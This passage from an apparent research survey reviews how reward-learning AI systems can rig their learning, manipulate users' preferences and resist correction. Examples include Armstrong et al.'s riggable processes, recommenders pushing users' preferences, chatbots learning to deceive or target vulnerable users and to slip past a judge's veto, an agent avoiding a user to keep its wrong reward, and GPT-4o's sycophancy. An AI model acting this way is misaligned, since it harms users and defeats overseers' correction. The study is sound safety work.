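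The converse is almost true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that redescribing the possible environments can make any unriggable process uninfluenceable without changing the probabilities of what the agent sees or the rewards it expects. A follow-up essay, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives the example of a ghost that has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, just as when the parents answer independently. Since the child asks only once, it can't tell the two cases apart, but with the ghost, the right career is fixed before the child asks.

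The proof in the paper changes the rewards attached to each environment, so it doesn't need a ghost. If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, it is half the banker's plus half the doctor's. When one parent says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker's reward function.

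The equivalence can fail when the child learns something new. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 80 per cent, while the chance that the father will say it stays at 50 per cent. Asking her now has an expected reward of 8.2, against 5.5 for asking him, so the process has become riggable. A diary written by the ghost would have changed both chances equally.

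An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The probability that its reward will be for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

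### Giving up reward for certain

Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1.

| Reward function | Reward if the child asks the mother | Reward if the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor's | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one more point under both reward functions. But the child would become a banker after asking the mother, for a reward of 9, and a doctor after asking the father, for a reward of 1. An agent that maximises the reward it expects to end up with therefore asks the mother, giving up the extra point to get the easier career.

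Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. If the process is unriggable, the probability of each career is the same whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father gives more reward under either career, so it also gives more on average. Asking the mother can be better only if it changes the probabilities of the two careers.

They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice with suitable reward functions. In a riggable process, there is a point where two actions lead to different expected conclusions. We can then set the rewards so that one conclusion gives far more reward than the other, and subtract a little from every reward that follows the action leading to it. The agent will still take that action, as the child does in the table. With other rewards, the same agent might behave well, so good behaviour in one setting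 doesn't show that its learning process is safe.

### The counterfactual repair

The paper's remedy is to make the reward depend on what people would have said if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written on paper in an envelope. The agent can't influence the function if someone wrote it an hour ago, but it can write its own if someone is due to write it in an hour. If the agent is told to maximise whatever someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

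To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they work out how likely the original process would be to produce each reward function under that policy. These probabilities give the fixed rule P(R | μ) that an uninfluenceable process needs, and they don't depend on the agent's actual choices. If the default is to ask the mother, the right career is whatever she would say, whether or not the agent asks her.

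Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a grid of twelve squares. One square contained money, worth 10 to a banker, and another contained a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. An agent with the original process received an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions until it asked a parent.

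| Parents' answers | What the agent with the original process did | Its true reward | True reward with the counterfactual process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both, either equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

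When both parents would say "doctor", asking either one would have left the agent with the doctor's reward function. It asked nobody, so it kept the mix, under which the money was worth 5. The agent could predict the parents' answers, but its learning process responded only to answers it had heard.

The researchers defined the correct career as the one the mother would name, which is also what the counterfactual agent pursued. With enough training it could hardly do worse, so its better scores are not independent evidence that the counterfactual process works. The experiment is more useful for showing what goes wrong without that process.

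### Why the safeguard fails when preferences can change

Conservation of expected evidence prevents a learner from expecting to shift its estimate of a fact in a chosen direction when its actions cannot change that fact. But its actions may change a person's future preferences. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a person will come to like an activity if the learner leaves her alone and a 90 per cent chance if it encourages her. If the learner receives a reward of 10 if she comes to like the activity and 4 if she doesn't, its expected reward is 5.2 for leaving her alone and 9.4 for encouraging her. Both forecasts can be correct, and the learner can still increase its expected reward by influencing what she comes to like.

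Bayes' rule allows this. The learner's later estimates will average 90 per cent if it decides to encourage her and 20 per cent if it decides to leave her alone. Conservation requires the average later estimate under each plan to equal the current estimate for that plan, but it does not limit how much the estimates differ between plans. Checking the forecasts against what happened would not reveal a problem either, since about nine in ten of the people the learner encouraged would like the activity.

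How she would respond to each treatment does stay fixed. If encouragement never puts anyone off, the two forecasts imply three kinds of people.

| Probability | If left alone | If encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Likes it | Likes it |
| 70% | Doesn't like it | Likes it |
| 10% | Doesn't like it | Doesn't like it |

The learner can ask her questions to find out which kind of person she is, and conservation protects what it learns from her answers. But for 70 per cent of people, the preference depends on the treatment, just as the child's career depends on which parent it asks when the parents disagree. The two parents correspond to two versions of the same person, and the learner's choice of treatment determines which version will exist.

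The tracking methods described earlier have the same gap. If stories about false call-outs raised the alarm customer's monthly chance of coming to rank autonomy above safety from 5 to 30 per cent, the learner's first prediction would be 37 per cent instead of 14.5, and both predictions could be accurate. A good model of drift therefore helps the learner track her preferences, but it also helps the learner choose which way to push them.

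### Evidence, feedback and the preference itself

A learner can alter the evidence it gathers, what a person reports, or what she actually prefers. Correct Bayesian reasoning accounts for selective evidence. A learner that stops asking questions when its estimate suits it may learn less, but it can't expect to move the estimate in its favour by stopping.

A badly designed rule does not provide this protection. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. Its rule is to accept a guard's answer once it is 99 per cent sure he is truthful. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure of one guard, expects him to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It can stop investigating, or take control of the guard and make him say "death".

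Altered feedback is harder to correct for. Suppose the learner gives a 20 per cent probability to a person liking an activity and offers her a discount for ticking a box that says she does. If she would tick it whether or not she likes the activity, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. But if the learner assumes that people who like the activity tick the box 90 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent, the estimate rises to 69 per cent. A system trained by trial and error to maximise its estimated reward could learn to offer discounts without representing that the answers are false.

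In principle, a correct model of how discounts affect answers would prevent this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such a model is hard to get because, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, designers have to assume a link between a person's reward function and her answers. They usually assume that she chooses better options more often, but that assumption does not describe answers that the learner has tampered with.

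A correct model does not protect against a learner that changes the preference itself. The person may then sincerely say she likes the activity, and the learner would be right to believe her.

### Does the repair work for drifting preferences?

The counterfactual repair can be extended to future preferences by having the learner serve the preferences the person would have had if it had left her alone. In the example, the learner would assume a 20 per cent chance that she likes the activity, whatever it did to her, so it would gain nothing by changing her preferences.

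However, Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose an assistant helps a woman find a job on the coast, where she takes up sailing. Without the assistant, she would have stayed inland and never sailed. When she asks it to book a sailing course, it still tries to satisfy the preferences she would have had inland. The longer it works for her, the more her actual life may diverge from that hypothetical one, which nobody can observe to check the assistant's estimate of those preferences.

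The other approach that Everitt and colleagues consider treats the person's true reward function as a hidden fact and her feedback as evidence about it. Under their assumptions, the agent has no reason to alter her feedback except to make it more informative. That could still be harmful, since the agent might interrogate her by force. Their analysis also assumes that the intended task stays fixed, which is false when her preferences drift.

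They also describe a way to let people correct an agent's reward function. In their example, an agent is at first mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks, and a user will change the reward function to reward diamonds instead if the agent passes by. An agent that plans for this change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would last has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

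This assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. A computer program can roughly meet that assumption, but a person's preferences affect the world because she acts on them. For example, a shop's software with a fixed reward for selling phone alarms would still gain by making customers want them.

A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* makes a related objection. If an agent's reward is always the amount its teacher smiles, its learning process is uninfluenceable because there is nothing to learn, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The reward is badly chosen, but the example shows that protecting the learning process does not by itself protect the person.

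Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has defended the Bayesian approach. In an assistance game, an assistant tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing it in advance. Shah argued that an assistant with the best policy for such a game would not rig its learning, because the reward function exists before the assistant acts and stays fixed throughout. He acknowledged that this policy might work poorly in the real world if a person's preferences changed partway through.

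Armstrong replies in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward function can include any change of preference. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked now but would want it after receiving some. The fixed function "she wants heroin if someone has already given it to her" fits both answers. A learner could maximise this function by giving her heroin, without rigging the learning process. Shah agreed that this would be a serious problem, but attributed it to faulty assumptions about her reward rather than to rigging.

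Both are right about the example, but redescribing a changing preference as a fixed one doesn't remove the difficulty. An observer who only watches the thirsty mice can harmlessly describe them as having one fixed preference, for water until they have drunk. But a learner that also controls when they drink can decide which part of that preference applies.

Forbidding all influence would not be a good solution either. Armstrong imagines a person who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to suggest that she try them, but wrong for it to force heroin on her or to stop her from ever acquiring a new taste. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning don't distinguish the strawberries from the heroin. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to draw the line using meta-preferences, people's preferences about how their own preferences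 may change, and to let these limit which policies a system may follow.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. This is awkward for a learner meant to follow changing values, since people may need to correct what it counts as evidence as well as its conclusions.

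Designers could instead build a learner that assumes it has no influence. The commenter warns that this assumption may be unsafe when the learner does have influence. Suppose such a learner encourages 1,000 people to try the activity and 900 come to like it. It will conclude that about 90 per cent of people liked it all along, although only 20 per cent would have liked it without encouragement. The learner has no plan to change anyone's preferences, but it will recommend the activity to more people and count each person who comes to like it as further evidence for its conclusion.

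## Recommenders and chatbots that change the preferences they learn from

A learner that would gain by changing people's preferences may never discover how. Researchers have tested whether learners discover this through ordinary training by training recommenders and chatbots on simulated people. Some evidence also comes from deployed systems and from experiments on real people.

### Users who adapt to their feeds

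In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated the users of a recommender, a system that chooses what content to show people. They represented each user's preference and each item as a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between her preference and the item, so it is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

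At each step the recommender shows the user a feed and she picks one item. Her chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the feed multiplied by e^(β × engagement), so the larger β is, the more reliably she picks what she likes. β depends on her preferences, with a peak of 1 when they are at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 when they are at 270. Suppose her engagement would be 1 with half the items in a feed and 0 with the other half. She picks one of the better items 73 per cent of the time if her preferences are at 80 degrees and 98 per cent of the time if they are at 270. The recommender therefore gets more engagement from users whose preferences are near 270 degrees.

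The user's preferences may change after each choice. The researchers adapted an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. The user expects future feeds to contain mostly the kinds of items that are most common in her present one, and she leans towards preferences that would make her enjoy those feeds more. She gives her existing preferences 90 per cent of the weight in this decision, but a recommender can still change them by filling her feed with one kind of item.

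The users started at around 130 degrees, and with random feeds most drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction drove them to the other peak, much further from where they began. One that maximised only immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect. Changing preferences was not part of either recommender's objective. In the terms of the previous section, the users' preferences were riggable, and training produced recommenders that exploited this.

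### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Companies see the feeds they show and the choices users make, but not users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the preferences. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice formula then uses this distribution to predict what she will pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the choices in 7,500 recorded histories.

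The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The program draws a feed from the new recommender, simulates the user's choice, adds both to her history and repeats. Averaging many simulated futures gives the expected drift. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices. The program can then use that estimate to predict how she would have changed with a different recommender.

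The forecasts were almost as accurate as exact calculations by a program that knew how the simulated users changed. But the researchers had to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. A moderately wrong formula did little damage, and a worse one did more.

To discourage unwanted shifts, the researchers compare a user's preferences with two references that they consider relatively safe. One is her initial preferences. The other is what they call her natural preferences, the ones she would have developed with random feeds. For each reference, the penalty is her present engagement minus the engagement that the same items would have had under the reference preferences. If each penalty has a weight of one third, the recommender in effect maximises

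present engagement + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences.

Suppose a user now rates one video 0.9, but would have rated it 0.2 at the start and 0.3 if she had been shown random feeds. She rates a second video 0.6 in all three cases. Without the penalty, the recommender shows her the first video. With the penalty, it shows her the second, because that video's three ratings add up to 1.8 and the first video's add up to 1.4.

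| Recommender | Present engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender gave users nothing of value by their original standards, although their engagement was the highest in the table. The penalty corrected this but reduced present engagement by 30 per cent. The researchers call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The high totals in the last two rows are weak evidence that the penalty picks out good recommenders, because those recommenders were trained to maximise the total.

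The recommenders in the table were trained and evaluated on the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the learned model for at least part of this. When the researchers trained long-term recommenders inside the learned model, the penalised one still did far better with the simulated users, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but was least accurate for those that shifted preferences most. A company that approved any recommender above a fixed score could therefore approve a harmful one.

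The reference preferences are also questionable. Random feeds moved the users' preferences by about 50 degrees, so even "natural" preferences depend on what people happened to see. The penalty applies to any new taste that a random feed wouldn't have produced, including one the user is glad to have.

### What the simulated users assume

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which long-term training would reward manipulation. Their experiment therefore shows that manipulation can happen, but not how often it does. The preferences users end up with also depend on the rule by which those preferences change, and other researchers have used very different rules.

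Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation, which means that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If p is a user's preference, q is the item and p · q is her score for it, her new preference points in the direction of

p + η (p · q) q,

where η sets how easily she changes. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, instead take their rules from three effects known from psychology. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Its formula is

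p + γ (q − p),

which moves her a fixed fraction γ of the way towards any item she sees.

Curmei and colleagues illustrate the effects with Alice, who dislikes sport but gets recommendations for it.

| Rule | How preferences move | What happens to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | Towards liked items, away from disliked ones | She dislikes sport more |
| Mere exposure | Towards whatever she sees | She comes to like sport |
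| Operant conditioning | Towards items that are better than she expected, away from those that are worse | It depends on her expectations |
| Hedonic adaptation | Back to a baseline | She dislikes sport as much as before |
| Carroll and colleagues' rule | Towards preferences that suit her expected feed | She leans towards sport |

The differences can be large. Suppose Alice's score for sport is −0.5 and she sees five sports videos. With η at 0.5, biased assimilation takes her score to −0.97. With γ at 0.3, mere exposure takes it to 0.75. (Dean and Morgenstern's main formula gives a slower rate of change than this, but their proof supports the faster one.)

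Under biased assimilation, a recommender can get high ratings while learning almost nothing about a user. It can pick any item she likes slightly and keep showing it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total rating lost this way, compared with perfect recommendations, stays below a fixed limit however long the process lasts. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes end up clustered around the same items, which the researchers call mode collapse.

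They therefore ask how a recommender could avoid moving preferences. Always showing the closest item fails, because the user's preference quickly moves towards that item. A random mix of items on different sides of her preference can work. If two items lie 30 degrees from it on opposite sides and she sees each half the time, the pulls balance and her preference stays between them.

If the items lie 60 degrees to either side, the balance is unstable. If she happens to see one item several times in a row, she likes it more and the other less, and the next item she sees then pulls her more strongly in the same direction. She ends up rating one item at 0.87 and the other at −0.87. Under mere exposure, the same mix would weaken her preference without changing its direction, so whether a feed polarises people can depend on which rule their preferences follow.

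Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee also requires that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time and that their initial preferences are known. They give conditions for inferring those preferences from people's reactions to recommendations, but each recommendation used to infer them also changes them a little.

Curmei and colleagues suggest testing such rules against data from real recommenders. For example, they would doubt any rule under which people end up consuming only one kind of content. They point to audits that found recommended content to be more diverse than what people consume on their own, and to others that did not find the strong polarisation or extremism that many theoretical models predict.

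### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3 and set up four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
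| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It also emerged in three sizes of Gemma 2, another family of language models.

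At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, whose profiles suggested independence, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

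The profiles matter for this result. Suppose a harmful answer raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. The answer raises the expected rating only if the user is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be susceptible. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the chatbot needs a clue that is about 80 times as common among them as among other users to reach that level. A profile that describes the user as gullible can provide such a clue.

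In further tests, the chatbot learned to target susceptible users without such a profile. In one, it learned to target users whose favourite colour was red, which marked the susceptible ones. In another, the opening messages were identical, so it had to identify susceptible users through conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with them and 20 per cent of those with others. But half the users in these tests were susceptible. At that proportion, and with the same ratings, a clue less than twice as common among susceptible users as among others would be enough for the chatbot to learn to target them. The tests therefore don't show that a chatbot could find a 2 per cent minority from conversation alone.

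In most of these settings, the chatbot did not change what users wanted. The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and the political users already had their opinions. The booking users came to believe something false, which raised their ratings. Only the advice setting came close to changing preferences, because users who had been unsure went on to try the harmful activity. The researchers designed that setting so that users would enjoy the activity and give higher ratings later, which they admit is unrealistic.

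### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful answers in therapy. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so those scores overstated how much safer it had become.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. The most harmful chatbots often scored no worse on them than the original model. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all, because the tests included no susceptible users to trigger the harmful behaviour.

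The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried judging harm with a simple question, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These versions often helped, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this because each answer looked harmless on its own. In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most harmful answers, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline answers that passed the veto.

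The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem.

The researchers simulated all the users with prompts they wrote themselves. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward such answers. That is plausible, but researchers can't learn from simulated users how large that minority is or how easily a chatbot could recognise it.

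### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot has since shown a milder version of the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

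The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

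OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

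In this episode, users' ratings were a poor guide to what would be good for them, though the ratings may have accurately reflected that people enjoyed the answers when they read them. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of whether users' beliefs or preferences changed during those few days, so the episode is evidence only about ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings should catch answers that people come to regret, but only if the chatbot hasn't also changed the standards people use to judge them. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that maximised long-term engagement shifted preferences the most.

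### When the next model learns from the last one's users

A developer that trains each new model on recent conversations may be training it on opinions that users took from the previous model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs with great confidence.

In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user takes a new, noisy measurement at every step. The chatbot combines the users' estimates, and the users combine the chatbot's estimate with their own measurements. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

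How far this goes depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the chatbot's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the chatbot, where a trust of 0.1 means treating the other's estimate as a tenth as precise as claimed. Each time old evidence travels from the users to the chatbot and back, its weight changes by a factor of

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this factor is 0.9, evidence from the first step returns with about 0.5 per cent of its weight after 50 round trips. If it is 1.1, the same evidence returns with 117 times its weight. New measurements then can't catch up, and the group becomes certain of whatever its early errors happened to suggest. With 100 users, any trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. (Their theorem, as printed, is about the average of each user's own measurements, which always approaches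 the truth. It must be meant for the combined estimates.)

Giving old comparisons less weight would not break this loop. If a user took an opinion from the chatbot last year and repeats it today, the learner treats the answer as new and gives it full weight. Correcting for this would require information about where the opinion came from.

The model concerns facts, about which beliefs can be wrong, but there may be no correct value ordering. In that case, the danger is that people's orderings become more alike and the learner treats the agreement it helped create as strong evidence for its estimate.

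Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model each held an opinion from a Reddit debate. Another copy read all the opinions, summarised them and presented itself as an authority, and the others revised their views. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the 100 copies how much to trust the authority, and none of them received new evidence. Language models may also defer to an authority more readily than people do.

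Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. After removing repetitive messages, the researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure fell just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

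This is weak evidence of lock-in. The data show what people wrote about, and someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for one kind of task may mention fewer moral topics without changing her mind about any of them. A new version of the chatbot may also be better at some tasks and so attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell, and that randomised experiments are needed to find out.

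### How much do real people change?

Psychologists have measured how exposure affects liking in controlled experiments, several of which Curmei and colleagues review.

| What people saw or heard | Change in how much they said they liked it |
|---|---|
| Pictures of invented products, shown repeatedly | Up 0.2 points on a 7-point scale per showing |
| The same, when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was | Up 0.03 points per showing |
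| A sticker they had chosen, over three days | Down 4.5 points out of 100 |
| Images from a web search, shown six times for 10 seconds | Down 1.75 to 7.75 points out of 100 |
| A song, between 10 seconds and one minute in | Down 15 points out of 100 |
| Paintings, shown three times for 15 seconds | Down about 12 points out of 100 |

Repetition made unfamiliar products more attractive but made songs and pictures less enjoyable. A recommender that repeats the same kind of content might therefore create a taste for it or make people tired of it. All of these figures are ratings of how people felt at the time. Among the studies with a stated length, the sticker study was the longest, at three days, and it recorded a feeling that faded. Liking a song less after a minute is also weak evidence of whether someone ranks privacy above safety.

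The evidence on chatbots mostly concerns beliefs and judgements. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. The evaluators gave wrong feedback because they believed wrong answers, which could happen without any change in their values. Qiu and colleagues cite other experiments in which contact with AI made people's opinions less diverse or their judgements more biased, but caution that much of this work used artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

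For recommenders, Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials that found echo chambers, in which repeated exposure to agreeable content entrenches people's opinions. They also list studies with opposing findings and report that systematic reviews are inconclusive. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and none of the later work described here measures it either.

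A small average effect could still include large changes in a few users. If a chatbot moved 2 per cent of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.4 points, and most trials would not detect it. Researchers would have to look separately at the people they expected to be susceptible.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some randomly chosen users. To learn about value orderings, researchers could ask both groups to rank their values and make choices outside the chatbot before the trial, at its end and some months later. If the groups differed only in how they rated the chatbot's answers, this would show only that the altered answers had changed their ratings. If they also made different choices elsewhere, and still did months after the answers returned to normal, that would be good evidence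 of a lasting change. Researchers would still need to ask about people's beliefs to know whether their values had changed.

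## Which preferences to serve when they change: the conspiracy-theory example

A trial showing that a chatbot had permanently changed people's values would not establish whether the change was good or bad for them. They might have rejected it beforehand and welcomed it afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should then serve. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. If the assistant were trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

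Carroll and colleagues set aside the difficulty of finding out what people want. They assume that the system has accurate information about every set of preferences a person could come to have, and about how its actions would move her from one set to another.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process with five parts:

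(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ).

S contains the possible situations, A the system's actions, and Θ the states of mind that the person could be in. A state of mind, θ, includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind together:

T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

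An action can therefore change both the world and the standards the person uses to judge it. Each reward function can also score actions that happen while she is in a different state of mind, just as a sober person can have a view on what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

A policy is optimal for a state of mind if it has the highest expected total reward when that state's reward function scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every state of mind the person could reach.

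To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system with one that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probability of any sequence of states of mind:

P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | do nothing).

The horizon H is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person, even by accident. For example, if a system earns reward only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, its objective creates an incentive for influence under this definition. This is true even though the system gains nothing from the change.

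### Adding up Bob's scores

In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves his original views unchanged or restores them.

| Who scores the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see conspiracy-theory content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is optimal for both, so it is unclear which Bob's preferences should be served.

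Suppose the recommender maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob's views change only after the first step, so original Bob scores that one. If the recommender keeps showing him conspiracy theories, converted Bob scores all the later steps.

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
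| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the recommender does best by converting Bob. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which must be a mistake.) Over an unlimited horizon, converting him remains optimal unless later rewards are discounted steeply, with each step counting for less than 55 per cent of the one before.

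If original Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should arguably score the first step much lower than −100. He would have to score it below −980 to prevent his conversion over 12 steps. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and original Bob could lower his again, with no natural end to the exchange. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

The sum also makes sense only if scores from different states of mind measure the same thing. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one state of mind gives the system 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her, while in the other she gives it 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 185. The influence may be good for her if she gives higher scores in the second state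 because she is much happier. But if she has only become a more generous judge, the system has overridden her preference without benefiting her.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The third column of the table gives the result for Bob if he starts with his original views and the horizon is at least three steps.

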